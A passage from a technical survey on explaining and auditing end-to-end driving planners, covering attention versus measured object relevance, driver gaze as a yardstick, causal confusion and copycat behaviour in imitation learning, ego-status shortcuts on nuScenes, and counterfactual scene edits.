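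Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, measured the influence directly in more than 80,000 simulated scenes with the newer PlanT 2.0. They removed each object in turn and computed

relevance = max(change in planned speed / 2.0 m/s, ADE between the two paths / 1.5 m)

An object counts as relevant if the result exceeds 1. If removing a car raises the planned speed by 3 m/s and shifts the path by 0.3 metres, its relevance is the larger of 1.5 and 0.2, so the car is relevant. The two divisors are high because PlanT 2.0 is sensitive to the order of the objects in its input. In 1% of cases, reordering them changed the plan by more than the divisors.

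They combined the attention weights in three ways: taking the last layer only, summing over all layers, and multiplying the layers together to trace how information flows. An object counted as marked if it ranked above the first sharp drop in the scores. The last layer did worst, and neither of the others was best throughout. These are the results for the sum, the method that Renz and colleagues had used, with the drop threshold chosen separately for each measure to give its best result:

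| Scene | Relevant objects found, if there is one | Relevant objects found, if there are two | Marked objects that were relevant, if one is marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, one lane each way | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight road, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Intersection, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

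The 98.3% is less impressive than it seems because the attention scores tend to highlight whatever is directly ahead, and on a single-lane road only the vehicle ahead is likely to matter. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this tendency comes from training, because the expert that PlanT 2.0 imitates bases its speed on the vehicle ahead. At one intersection, the scores highlighted a car ahead that was already leaving but not one that was crossing PlanT's path.

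Removing objects one at a time may make attention look somewhat worse than it is. In a queue, removing the nearest car leaves the next one a few metres further on, so the planned speed may stay low. The nearest car would then count as irrelevant even though PlanT was responding to it. This could account for some of the false alarms on straight roads, but not for the crossing car, whose removal did change the plan.

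## Driver gaze as a yardstick for network attention

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez could compare attention with the effect of removing an object because PlanT takes a list of objects as its input. A camera image has no such list, so some researchers instead compare a network's attention with where human drivers look. The network seems to have learned what matters if its map highlights the pedestrian whom drivers watch, and something seems wrong if it highlights a billboard.

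### Two ways of recording gaze

*Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (Palazzi, Abati and colleagues, 2017) describes the DR(eye)VE dataset, for which eight drivers wore eye-tracking glasses on real roads while a roof-mounted camera filmed the scene. Each of the 74 five-minute sequences includes only one driver's gaze, because no one else can meet the same traffic at the same moment.

An eye tracker yields points, and a gaze map has to cover the whole image. The team made one for each frame as follows:

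1. Take the gaze points from the 25 frames around the current one, about a second, and project them onto the current roof-camera image.
2. Centre a bell-shaped spot on each point, with a variance of 200 pixels to allow for the tracker's error.
3. Give each pixel the highest value that any spot has there. Because the values are not added up, a brief glance at a traffic light counts as much as a long stare at the road.
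4. Divide by the total, so that the map adds up to 1.

Routine driving contains few emergencies, so Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations*, built the gaze dataset BDD-A in a laboratory, using dashcam clips that run from 6.5 seconds before a braking event to 3.5 seconds after it. Viewers imagined that they were driving instructors and pressed a key whenever they would have warned the student. Each map combines the gaze of at least four viewers. A driver looks at one place at a time, so combining viewers can reveal several things that need watching, and averaging weakens stray glances at trees.

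| | DR(eye)VE | BDD-A |
|---|---|---|
| Whose gaze | 8 drivers, one per sequence | 45 viewers, at least four per clip |
| Material | 74 sequences, 6 hours | 1,232 clips, 3.5 hours |
| Cars per frame | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Pedestrians per frame | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Xia and colleagues also showed DR(eye)VE clips to laboratory viewers, whose gaze maps covered a larger share of the cars, pedestrians and cyclists than the drivers' own maps did. When 32 other people chose which map was closer to where a good driver would look, they preferred the laboratory map in 71% of 736 trials. But they were judging where a driver should look, not where drivers do look. Laboratory viewers don't steer or face any risk, and Palazzi and colleagues cite evidence that the lighter mental load in controlled experiments changes what people attend to.

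### Scoring a map against gaze

Most studies report two scores. The first is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) from Kim and colleagues' training penalty, with the human gaze map *h* in place of the controller's weights and the map under test *m* in place of the sentence writer's. Lower is better, and the score rises quickly when *m* gives little weight to a place where people looked. The second is the correlation coefficient (CC), where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship:

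CC = Σ (h_i − h̄)(m_i − m̄) / √[Σ (h_i − h̄)² · Σ (m_i − m̄)²]

Here h̄ and m̄ are the averages of the two maps over the image regions *i*.

Suppose an image has three regions: the road ahead, the kerb and everything else. Drivers normally divide their gaze 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. When a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the shares become 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Two invented maps then score as follows for the pedestrian frame:

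| Map | Road ahead | Kerb | Elsewhere | KL | CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed map of the usual gaze | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.08 | −0.36 |
| Map that partly responds to the pedestrian | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

If the pedestrian appears in one frame in ten, the fixed map misses the pedestrian every time but still has a mean KL of only 0.11, because it is perfect in the other nine frames.

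### What gaze models predict well and badly

Real gaze has the same imbalance. Drivers mostly watch the vanishing point, where the road meets the horizon, and look away from it less as they go faster. A fixed map that averages gaze over all the training data is therefore hard to beat. In *Learning Where to Attend Like a Human Driver* (Palazzi, Solera and colleagues, 2016), the simpler of two networks did worse than this map, with a KL divergence of 1.73 against 1.65.

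Better networks beat the average map, but by much less than one might expect. Both teams also scored the frames in which gaze departs from its usual place. For DR(eye)VE, these are stretches where the driver looked away to do something, such as turn or overtake. For BDD-A, they are all frames whose gaze map has a KL divergence above 2 from the clip's average.

| Test frames | KL, average map | KL, gaze model | CC, average map | CC, gaze model |
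|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR(eye)VE, all | 1.60 | 1.40 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| DR(eye)VE, unusual gaze | 2.35 | 1.80 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| BDD-A, all | 1.50 | 1.24 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| BDD-A, unusual gaze | 1.87 | 1.67 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The gaze models do worst in the frames that matter most for safety. A model trained on DR(eye)VE had a KL divergence of 1.95 on BDD-A, worse than the average map, and missed many pedestrians and cyclists. Xia and colleagues improved their model by training it more often on frames with unusual gaze. Their viewers had looked at 33% of the pedestrians in the clips, while 48% of the pedestrians the model marked were ones the viewers had looked at. The model therefore picked out the relevant people better than chance but was still wrong about half the time.

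Newer models score better. In *FocusDrive*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on gaze and report a KL of 0.96 and a CC of 0.67 on BDD-A scenes. On recordings of accidents, the KL was 1.56 and the CC was 0.52.

### Driving networks trained with gaze

If gaze marks what matters for driving, a network that uses it should drive better. *Periphery-Fovea Multi-Resolution Driving Model guided by Human Attention* (Xia, Kim and colleagues, 2019) tests this with a network that predicts a car's speed one second ahead. The network receives the whole frame at a low resolution of 72 by 128 pixels, plus two sharp patches from the original image. A frozen gaze model trained on BDD-A determines where to cut the patches.

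| Sharp patches | Mean speed error (km/h) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 |
| Two at random | 11.2 |
| Image centre | 9.4 |
| Two likeliest gaze points | 9.1 |
| Two points drawn at random in proportion to predicted gaze | 8.5 |

Random patches made the network worse, so extra detail alone does not help. The improvement over central patches was 0.3 km/h with the likeliest gaze points and 0.9 km/h with points drawn at random from the gaze map. Drawing the points spreads the patches over more of the scene from one frame to the next. The gain over the network without patches was larger in scenes where the annotators' reasons mentioned pedestrians. The experiments did not include points drawn from an average gaze map, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on the particular frame. All the tests were open-loop.

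The design does make one limited explanation faithful. Fine detail outside the two patches can't have directly affected the prediction for that frame, because the network never receives it. But the network does receive a blurred version of the whole frame, and a memory carries over earlier patches.

Makrigiorgos, Shafti and colleagues (2019), in *Human Visual Attention Prediction Boosts Learning & Performance of Autonomous Driving Agents*, recorded gaze from people driving in a virtual-reality version of the simulator CARLA and trained a gaze model on it. They then trained five driving networks to imitate CARLA's automatic driver. The score is the weighted mean absolute error in steering, throttle, brake and speed over 150,000 recorded frames:

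- With the raw image, the error was 0.0153.
- With the image dimmed away from the predicted gaze, it was 0.0162.
- With the image blacked out away from the predicted gaze, it was 0.0168.
- With the image blacked out according to the average gaze map, it was 0.0385.
- With both the raw and the blacked-out image, each going through its own convolutional layers, it was 0.0114, or 25.5% below the raw image.

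The 25.5% gain may come partly from network size, because the network also has a second set of convolutional layers and the team did not test a version that received the raw image twice. The test with blacked-out images is better evidence about gaze. Removing most of the picture raised the error only slightly when predicted gaze determined what to keep, but more than doubled it when the average map did. The places where people look in a given scene therefore contain most of the information a network needs to imitate this driver. These networks, too, were never tested by letting them drive.

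*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses human gaze to counter causal confusion. Its training objective penalises the difference between the gaze map and the average activity in the last convolutional layer, so the network learns to respond most strongly where the human looked. The network needs no gaze data after training. In closed-loop tests in CARLA, its driving score was 8.2% higher than that of plain imitation on routes from the training data and 8.5% higher on unseen routes. The team chose ten driving tasks with a high risk of causal confusion and trained only one network per method, so the gain on ordinary driving is uncertain.

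Their tests on Atari video games give better evidence of why the method works. Gaze helped more when the screen also displayed the player's previous action, a misleading cue that an imitator may learn to copy. The average gain over plain imitation was 27.1% with this cue and 13.0% in the normal games. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method is not designed for networks that copy past actions from a sequence of frames.

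Liu and colleagues asked a person to mark the single most important object in 13.1% of their training scenes, and trained a VLA to name and locate such an object before planning. These marks reflect considered judgement rather than recorded gaze. The VLA scored 91.1 out of 100 on a planning benchmark of real recordings, compared with 90.2 for a version that reasoned only in text.

### Gaze as a test of a network

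Researchers have used gaze more often to train networks than to test them. One exception is *Matching Representations of Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Eye Gaze for Human-Machine Interaction* (2021), which compared drivers' gaze with layer-wise relevance propagation maps for a network that predicts driving behaviour. The more specific the network was to the driving task, the more its maps resembled gaze. Another 2021 study, *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents*, recorded gaze as a reference for explanations of a network that anticipates accidents.

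The best argument for comparing saliency maps with gaze is that gaze comes from outside the network and can contradict its map. In one BDD-A clip, the driver has a green light but must brake for two people crossing against the red. The viewers' gaze map highlights those two people but not other pedestrians nearby. If a planner's saliency map were dark where the two are crossing, an engineer would have good reason to suspect that the planner was ignoring the hazard.

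A mismatch between driver gaze and a network's saliency map often doesn't indicate a fault in the network or the map, though. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021), in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, point out that the sharpest vision covers only about 2 degrees of a visual field more than 200 degrees wide, and that people can shift attention without moving their eyes. Experienced drivers can keep a car in its lane with peripheral vision alone, looking at the vanishing point while the lane lines stay at the edges of their view. PilotNet's maps highlight the lane lines, and the shift experiment suggests that this is correct. Those maps would score badly against gaze because PilotNet has no peripheral vision and must get the lane's position from somewhere in the image.

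Gaze is not a reliable record of the driver's reasons either. Drivers at T-junctions sometimes look towards an approaching motorcycle, fail to notice it and pull out. They also look at buildings, trees and advertisements. For DR(eye)VE, annotators had to separate such inattentive stretches from the useful ones by hand, along with cases where gaze depended on the person, such as a road sign that only a stranger to the area would read. Hamid, Akbar and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Modeling of Driver Attention Shifts with a Vision-Language Model*, add that a gaze heatmap does not show which object the driver is monitoring or why a shift of gaze matters.

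Agreement with gaze is the weaker evidence of the two, because an explanation can match gaze without being faithful to the network. Anyone could present the output of a good gaze model as the explanation of any driving network, even the one that Safaei and colleagues trained to steer by a patch in the corner of the image, and it would match gaze well and look natural. Palazzi and colleagues showed 50 people videos blurred according to real, predicted or average gaze and asked whether the gaze was human. The answers were right only about 55% of the time.

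The maps from *GABRIL* have a milder form of this problem. Banayeeanzade and colleagues present them as explanations of what the network attends to, but training pushed those same maps towards human gaze. Like VisualBackProp's maps, they also stop at the last convolutional layer. The better driving scores, rather than the maps' resemblance to gaze, are evidence that the training changed the network's behaviour.

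Agreement with human gaze is even easier to achieve with large vision-language models. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf models, with no training on gaze, prioritise places in an image much as people do when searching for an object. Their use in driving still needs tests on moving images. A VLA built on such a model might have humanlike attention before it had learned to drive.

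A planner's attention can look sensible even without a comparison to human gaze. In *VLG-Drive*, the planner gives 36.9% of its attention to the front-left camera and 23.6% to the front-right when the route turns left, and roughly the reverse when it turns right. A driver's glances would probably follow the same pattern, but only the replacement test showed that the planner relied on what it attended to.

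Gaze is most useful for choosing where to intervene. If viewers watch a pedestrian that the planner's saliency map doesn't highlight, researchers can remove the pedestrian from the images and recompute the path. A large change means the map missed a cause. If the path stays the same in a scene where the car should yield, the planner is probably ignoring the pedestrian, and the map was right.

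## Brake lights, copied actions and ego status: what imitation-trained policies rely on

If a planner ignores a pedestrian, its output must depend on something else. In networks trained by imitation, that is often information about the car's own motion, such as its speed or previous action. This information predicts the driver's next action so well in recordings that ordinary test scores don't reveal the network's reliance on it.

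### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two hypothetical networks trained on the same recordings. Network A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a lamp comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both match the recordings well. On the road, B brakes for pedestrians, while A brakes only when the lamp is already lit.

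The causal graph of this example has four arrows:

- from the driver's earlier braking to the lamp
- from the pedestrian's earlier position to the pedestrian's position now
- from the pedestrian's earlier position to the driver's earlier braking
- from the pedestrian's position now to the driver's braking now

The brake lamp does not cause the driver to brake now, but the two occur together because the pedestrian who made the driver brake a moment ago is usually still there.

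In most machine learning, an extra input that predicts the answer does little harm, because the test data come from the same source as the training data. But a driving policy (any rule or network that turns input into actions) affects its own later inputs, so on the road the dashboard brake lamp reflects the policy's braking instead of the expert's. Masking the dashboard can therefore improve driving by removing a misleading input.

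Statistics on the recordings may not reveal the mistake. De Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar, a toy task in which a car has to rock its way up a hill, after adding the expert's previous action to the input. The previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's next action, while the two real causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits. Once the previous state and action were known, each of the three shared less than 0.03 bits with the next action, because the present state follows almost entirely from the previous one. A standard test for causes would therefore have rejected the two real causes along with the previous action.

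They also compared networks given the previous action with networks that weren't, on MountainCar, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a digit on the screen. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the network given the digit predicted the expert's moves better but scored fewer points.

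De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment that Dequan Wang and colleagues ran in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two identical networks received overhead images, and one also received the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
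| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with past positions did better on the recordings but drove worse, so the fault showed up only in a closed-loop test. Distance is a safer comparison than collisions, which varied widely between runs (the standard deviation for that network was 5.72).

### Searching over causal graphs

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to train policies for many possible causal graphs and then use interventions to choose between them:

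1. Reduce the input to a short list of numbers, each ideally describing one thing in the scene. For the Atari games, a compression network produced 30 or 50 numbers.
2. Write each candidate graph as a mask of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for every number that may influence the action. A list of *n* numbers has 2ⁿ masks.
3. Train one network on all the masks. For each training example, draw a random mask *G*, set the excluded numbers in the input *X* to zero, and give the network both the result and the mask, so that action = f(X ⊙ G, G). The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The trained network contains one policy per mask.
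4. Score some of the masks by intervention. In trial driving, the policy for a mask controls the car and collects a total reward. In expert queries, an expert says what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most, and each mask scores by its agreement with the expert.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the score from the mask's entries, try promising masks more often, and repeat. Keep the entries with positive weights.

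Suppose the list has only two entries, the pedestrian and the lamp, and the score is the distance driven before a collision. In four invented trials, the policy that uses only the pedestrian drives 10 km, the one that uses both drives 2 km, and the ones that use only the lamp or neither drive 1 km each. The regression weight is (10 + 2)/2 − (1 + 1)/2 = 5 for the pedestrian and (2 + 1)/2 − (10 + 1)/2 = −4 for the lamp, so the search keeps the pedestrian and drops the lamp.

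With trial runs, the method found the true causes in MountainCar and the hopping robot within tens of attempts. In Pong and UpNDown it matched networks trained without the digit, and in the driving game Enduro it did better than the confused network. Expert queries worked on the two simpler tasks but not on the Atari games.

None of these tests involved a realistic car. Trial driving also lets bad policies crash, so it can only be done in simulators. The method needs an input list in which each number describes one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the three MountainCar numbers by a rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 after trial runs and from −140 to −165 after expert queries.

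In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) object that the method requires too much computation for driving because the number of graphs grows exponentially. The search avoids most of that computation because the regression has only one weight per entry, but the network in step 3 still has to learn a policy for every mask. Their alternative compresses an overhead drawing of nearby vehicles into 128 numbers and keeps those whose past values improve a prediction of the car's speed, a criterion called Granger causality. Two of the numbers met this criterion, both related to the vehicle in front.

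On 100 tasks in CARLA, their policy got stuck or hit a car in 20%, compared with 65% and 77% for two earlier imitation planners. But a version that used all 128 numbers failed in 22%, so selecting the supposed causes added little. A version with a less cleanly separated compression failed in 81%. Granger causality also tests only whether one variable helps predict another, without intervening on either. A dashboard brake lamp would probably pass, because it helps predict that the car will slow down.

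### Cars that stop and never restart

Causal confusion in driving often involves the car's own speed. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained a network to imitate CARLA's automatic driver from one camera image, the current speed and a navigation command. A car waiting at a red light in the recordings is almost always still waiting in the next frame. Low speed is therefore correlated with no throttle, and a network can learn to keep a stationary car stopped. Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem.

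The inertia problem appeared in tests on NoCrash, a closed-loop benchmark in which the car must finish 25 routes in empty, regular or dense traffic, and any significant collision ends the run. A run counted as an inertia failure if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. Larger training sets contained more waiting but little more variety. The share of inertia failures rose with the amount of training data, and most of the best driving came from networks trained on 10 hours of recordings rather than 50 or 100.

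As a remedy, Codevilla and colleagues added a second output to predict the car's speed from the image. This trains the shared image layers to represent things related to speed, such as free road ahead or the state of a traffic light, so the network depends less on the speed input. In a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% in empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still failed to restart.

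Two networks trained identically except for the random seed also drove differently. One hit other vehicles more often, and the other tended to stop when there was no hazard. An explanation of one trained network may therefore be wrong for another, even if both learned from the same recordings.

### Copying the previous action

Restarting after a stop is one case of the copycat problem. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a car at a red light that turns green. A policy that repeats the expert's last action makes only one mistake in the recording, when the light changes. When the policy drives the car itself, it repeats its own last action, so the car never moves.

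Wen and colleagues explain when training will prefer this policy. Let ε be the share of frames in which the expert's action changes unexpectedly, and suppose the copying policy has an error of 1 in those frames and 0 elsewhere. Its mean squared error is then ε. Training prefers it to a policy that really drives well whenever

mean squared error of the good policy > ε

Even a good policy never matches the expert perfectly, so the inequality can easily hold. In 1,000 frames with 10 changes, the copying policy has an error of 0.01. A policy that responds to the traffic light but is off by 0.15 in every frame has an error of 0.15² = 0.0225, more than twice as much.

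Removing the previous action from the input does not solve this if the network receives several recent images, because it can infer the action from how the scene moved. Researchers have tried several remedies that keep the images as input.

**History dropout** randomly removes information about past motion during training. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) describes its use in Waymo's ChauffeurNet, which was trained without its record of past positions in half of the examples. The network must sometimes plan without this record, but it can still copy past motion when the record is available.

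**Keyframe weighting.** Wen and colleagues first train a small network to predict the next action from past actions alone. Frames where it fails badly are likely to be moments when the expert responded to something outside the car, so they get more weight in the main training. With a weight of 5 on the 10 changes in the example, the copying policy's error becomes 50/1,040 = 0.048, which is higher than the error of the policy that watches the light. The method penalizes copying more heavily, but the policy can still use past actions to predict the next one, and someone has to choose the weights by trial.

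*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) splits the network in two. A memory module receives the current image and six earlier ones, and learns to predict how much the action will change. A policy module receives only the current image and the memory module's latent features. Because the memory module predicts only the change, it isn't rewarded for knowing the previous action, so its features should contain little information about that action. Training the policy module also doesn't change the memory module.

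Chuang and colleagues compared these remedies on NoCrash in dense traffic, after removing the speed input from all the networks. The table gives the number of successful episodes and, for three methods, the result of an intervention. They replaced the six earlier images with copies of the current one, as if the car had been standing still, and counted how often a policy that had been driving on now stopped.

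| Training method | Successes, training town | Successes, new town | Stopped when the past was frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 13.1 | 2.0 | not tested |
| Seven images | 34.1 | 15.3 | 40.88% |
| Seven images, history dropout | 35.6 | 11.3 | not tested |
| Seven images, keyframe weighting | 41.9 | 16.3 | 22.96% |
| Seven images, residual action prediction | 52.0 | 25.7 | 16.18% |

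The earlier images helped here, unlike the past positions in Grand Theft Auto V, because a single image without a speed reading does not show how anything is moving. The network with seven images was still copying, since two-fifths of its decisions to drive on depended on evidence that the car was already moving. History dropout made almost no difference to driving in the training town.

Freezing the images is the most direct test of copying in these studies, though its percentages may be somewhat high because it also makes every other vehicle look stationary. Chuang and colleagues state that nothing in the scenes required a stop, but their formula does not exclude frames with moving traffic ahead, where stopping for a car that seems to have halted could be sensible. In the best method, the memory features alone succeeded in no episodes, and the complete network failed in about half of the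 dense-traffic episodes in the training town.

### Planning without cameras on nuScenes

The most awkward evidence came from nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore that became the usual open-loop test for planners. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues at Baidu (2023) trained a planner that received no images, only 21 numbers giving the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight. Its three simple layers turned these into a path for the next three seconds.

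Its average displacement error (ADE), averaged over the first one, two and three seconds, was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a planner that uses cameras and ego status. With only past positions as input, the error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49, then velocity to 0.35 and the command to 0.29. The command contains some information about the future trajectory, because the benchmark derives it from where the recorded car went in the next three seconds.

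The planner, AD-MLP, had a slightly higher collision rate than VAD, 0.19% against 0.14%, but the difference is two or three samples out of 4,819. The collision measure was also unreliable. It divides the road into half-metre squares and counts about 2% of the human drivers' own paths as collisions. Zhai and colleagues called their planner an impractical toy and took its score as a criticism of the benchmark.

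In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) built Ego-MLP, a similar planner without the past positions, which come from a human driver. They scored it and other planners with the same code and added a new measure, the share of planned paths that cross a kerb.

| Planner | Error (m) | Collisions | Kerb crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no ego status | 1.03 | 0.77% | 1.93% |
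| UniAD, ego status in the planner | 0.46 | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, no ego status | 1.25 | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, ego status in the planner | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 | 1.08% | 8.62% |

On the two usual measures, the planners with cameras matched Ego-MLP only when they also received ego status. Driving straight at a constant speed had a lower error than UniAD or VAD without ego status, because 73.9% of the data show a car going straight. The benchmark could even penalise planners for using the road layout. When Li and colleagues taught their own simple planner to recognise that layout, its error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, while its kerb crossings fell from 4.26% to 2.60%.

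Strong scores from a planner without cameras show only that the benchmark doesn't require cameras. Li and colleagues tested what VAD itself relied on by altering its inputs. With every camera image blank, VAD detected nothing, yet its error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. With correct images but half the true speed as input, the error was 3.19 metres. With an input speed of 100 metres per second, it was 208 metres.

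Blanking the images gives better evidence of a shortcut than falsifying the speed, because any sensible planner needs the car's speed to start its path and should plan badly when the reading is wrong. Blank images also did more damage than the average error suggests, with collisions rising from 0.33% to 0.54% and kerb crossings from 2.47% to 3.71%. VAD was using its cameras, but mainly in the minority of scenes where it had to avoid something, so the average hid the effect. The kerb measure can also mislead, since VAD scored best on it when the speed was set to zero and its planned paths were nearly stationary.

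AD-MLP had a closed-loop success rate of 1% on *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that recreates real traffic in simulation. It also had the highest open-loop error among the planners tested, because the recordings contain more varied driving than nuScenes does. Open-loop tests can therefore expose reliance on ego status if the scenes are difficult enough. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) still describes error on nuScenes as the main way of evaluating these planners.

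In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) trace the shortcut to planners that mix ego status into the bird's-eye-view grid early on. They argue that dropout and resampling don't prevent this. Their planner has one branch that builds its grid without ego status and another that uses it, and a final module combines the two plans. This makes the scene's contribution easier to isolate, but the final module could still learn to favour the branch with ego status. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes the problem to noise in the experts' driving and proposes training mainly on signals from the network's own perception.

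### The same past with a different destination

Zhou and colleagues built a closed-loop test in which the car's past motion no longer predicts its future motion. They kept the first second of motion from 3,888 recorded scenarios in the Waymo Open Dataset, then generated other destinations the car could have reached by turning, changing lane or going straight. This gave about 9,096 scenarios, many with identical pasts but different goals.

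Their imitation planner receives the past positions of road users and a map rather than images, and predicts six possible paths. It reached the goal in 51% of the original scenarios. On the larger set it reached the goal in 31%, even though they always used the predicted path that ended nearest the goal. They then added reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error, with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions and leaving the road.

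| Training | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.1% | 32.8% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Both | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

The combined policy reached the goal far more often, but it crashed or left the road in 49% of scenarios, twice as often as imitation alone. Zhou and colleagues label the last column "stuck", although it would include a car that drove safely to the wrong place. The comparison is uneven because only the combined policy receives the destination as an input. An imitation planner trained with the destination would show how much of the gain comes from that input and how much from reinforcement learning.

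## Removing and editing objects in the scene

A scene edit changes a single thing in the image, such as a parked van, to test whether the planner responds to it. Blanking the cameras or freezing past frames shows only how much the planner depends on its images as a whole.

Researchers use scene edits in two ways. They can test an object they have already chosen, for example by deleting a pedestrian to see whether the car still stops. They can also search automatically for the smallest change to the image that flips the decision, then inspect what changed. They call the resulting image a counterfactual explanation.

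### Deleting each object in turn

Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, took the first approach. They used Honda recordings in which a driver stopped, yielded or swerved for something, and wanted to identify what it was. They trained a network to predict from about a second of video whether the driver would go or stop. The go or stop label was its only training signal, so nobody told the network which object mattered. To find the object:

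1. Detect and track every object in the clip.
2. Take out one object. The network uses partial convolutions, which skip masked pixels and fill the gap from the surroundings. The object also disappears from the list of tracked objects that the network receives.
3. Run the network again and record its score for "go".
4. Repeat for every object, and pick the one whose removal gives the highest score.

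The network also had to be trained on scenes with missing objects. In frames where the driver drove on, the team deleted a random object and kept the label "go", since removing an object that had not stopped the driver should not change the decision. They could not do the same for frames where the driver stopped. If a car is waiting behind another at a red light, deleting the car in front does not mean that the driver would go.

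The test set has 630 frames in which annotators marked the responsible object. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten thresholds for how much the chosen box must overlap the marked one.

| Method | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random object | 15.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Object with most predicted gaze | 16.8 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 21.3 |
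| Object with most attention | 36.5 | 21.2 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Attention, then masking | 41.9 | 21.5 | 34.6 | 62.7 |
| Deleting each object | 43.0 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 81.0 |

The fourth method also intervenes, since it adapts Kim and Canny's masking test. The two methods that intervene therefore ranked first and second in every column. The gaze model did little better than chance because its predictions clustered around the vanishing point.

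These scores measure agreement with people, not faithfulness. As Li, Chan and Chen explain in *DROID* (2021), an extended version of the work, the annotators marked the closest object in the category that the dataset already gave as the cause. If the cause was "crossing vehicle", they marked the nearest vehicle, although the driver may have been waiting for the one behind it. If the network stopped for the wrong object and the deletions correctly revealed this, the test would count it as an error. The method also assumes that a vehicle or pedestrian is responsible, and it always names one.

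The deletion method gave wrong results in one scene where several people were crossing together. Deleting any one of them produced a high score for "go", although a car should still stop for the others. Li and colleagues suspected that the partial convolutions were also weakening the neighbouring pedestrians. When they instead painted out each person by hand in a separate copy of the image and ran the same network without partial convolutions, the scores for "go" fell, as they should.

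### Searching for the smallest change

A search for the smallest change that flips a network's output cannot simply work on pixels, because many tiny changes that people cannot see will flip it. Researchers call an image altered in this way an adversarial example. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) point out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and argue that the difference is whether the change means something to a person.

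Three methods use an image generator to avoid invisible changes. Each explains a classifier that predicts from a single image whether the car can move forward or should stop, and some of the classifiers also cover turns. These classifiers are simpler than planners that output a path, so the findings apply only to the classifiers.

Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, in *STEEX*, describe an image by a layout and a set of style codes. The layout assigns every pixel to one of 20 classes, such as road, car or traffic light. Each class has a style code, a list of numbers that describes its appearance. The layout stays fixed, and the search adjusts the codes to minimise

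−log M(y | G(S, z)) + λ Σ_c ‖z_c − z_c⁰‖²

Here *G* is the generator, *S* is the layout, *z* is the style codes and *z*⁰ is their original values. *M* is the classifier's probability for the opposite decision *y*, and λ is 0.3. The first term rewards flipping the decision and the second penalises large changes. The user can restrict the search to chosen classes.

The search flipped the decision in more than 99.5% of cases. In one scene, a stopped car blocked the lane at a traffic light, and the classifier's decision was to stop. Changing only the traffic light flipped the decision to "move forward", even though the stopped car was still there. Red or green gleams on buildings could also flip the decision.

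*STEEX* cannot move, add or remove anything, because its layout is fixed. It also has one style code per class, so it restyles all the cars together. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removes both limits. Its generator builds a scene from 40 blobs, each with its own style code and five numbers for its position and shape. The search can change any of these while the generator and classifier stay fixed. A blob disappears if its size drops to zero or below.

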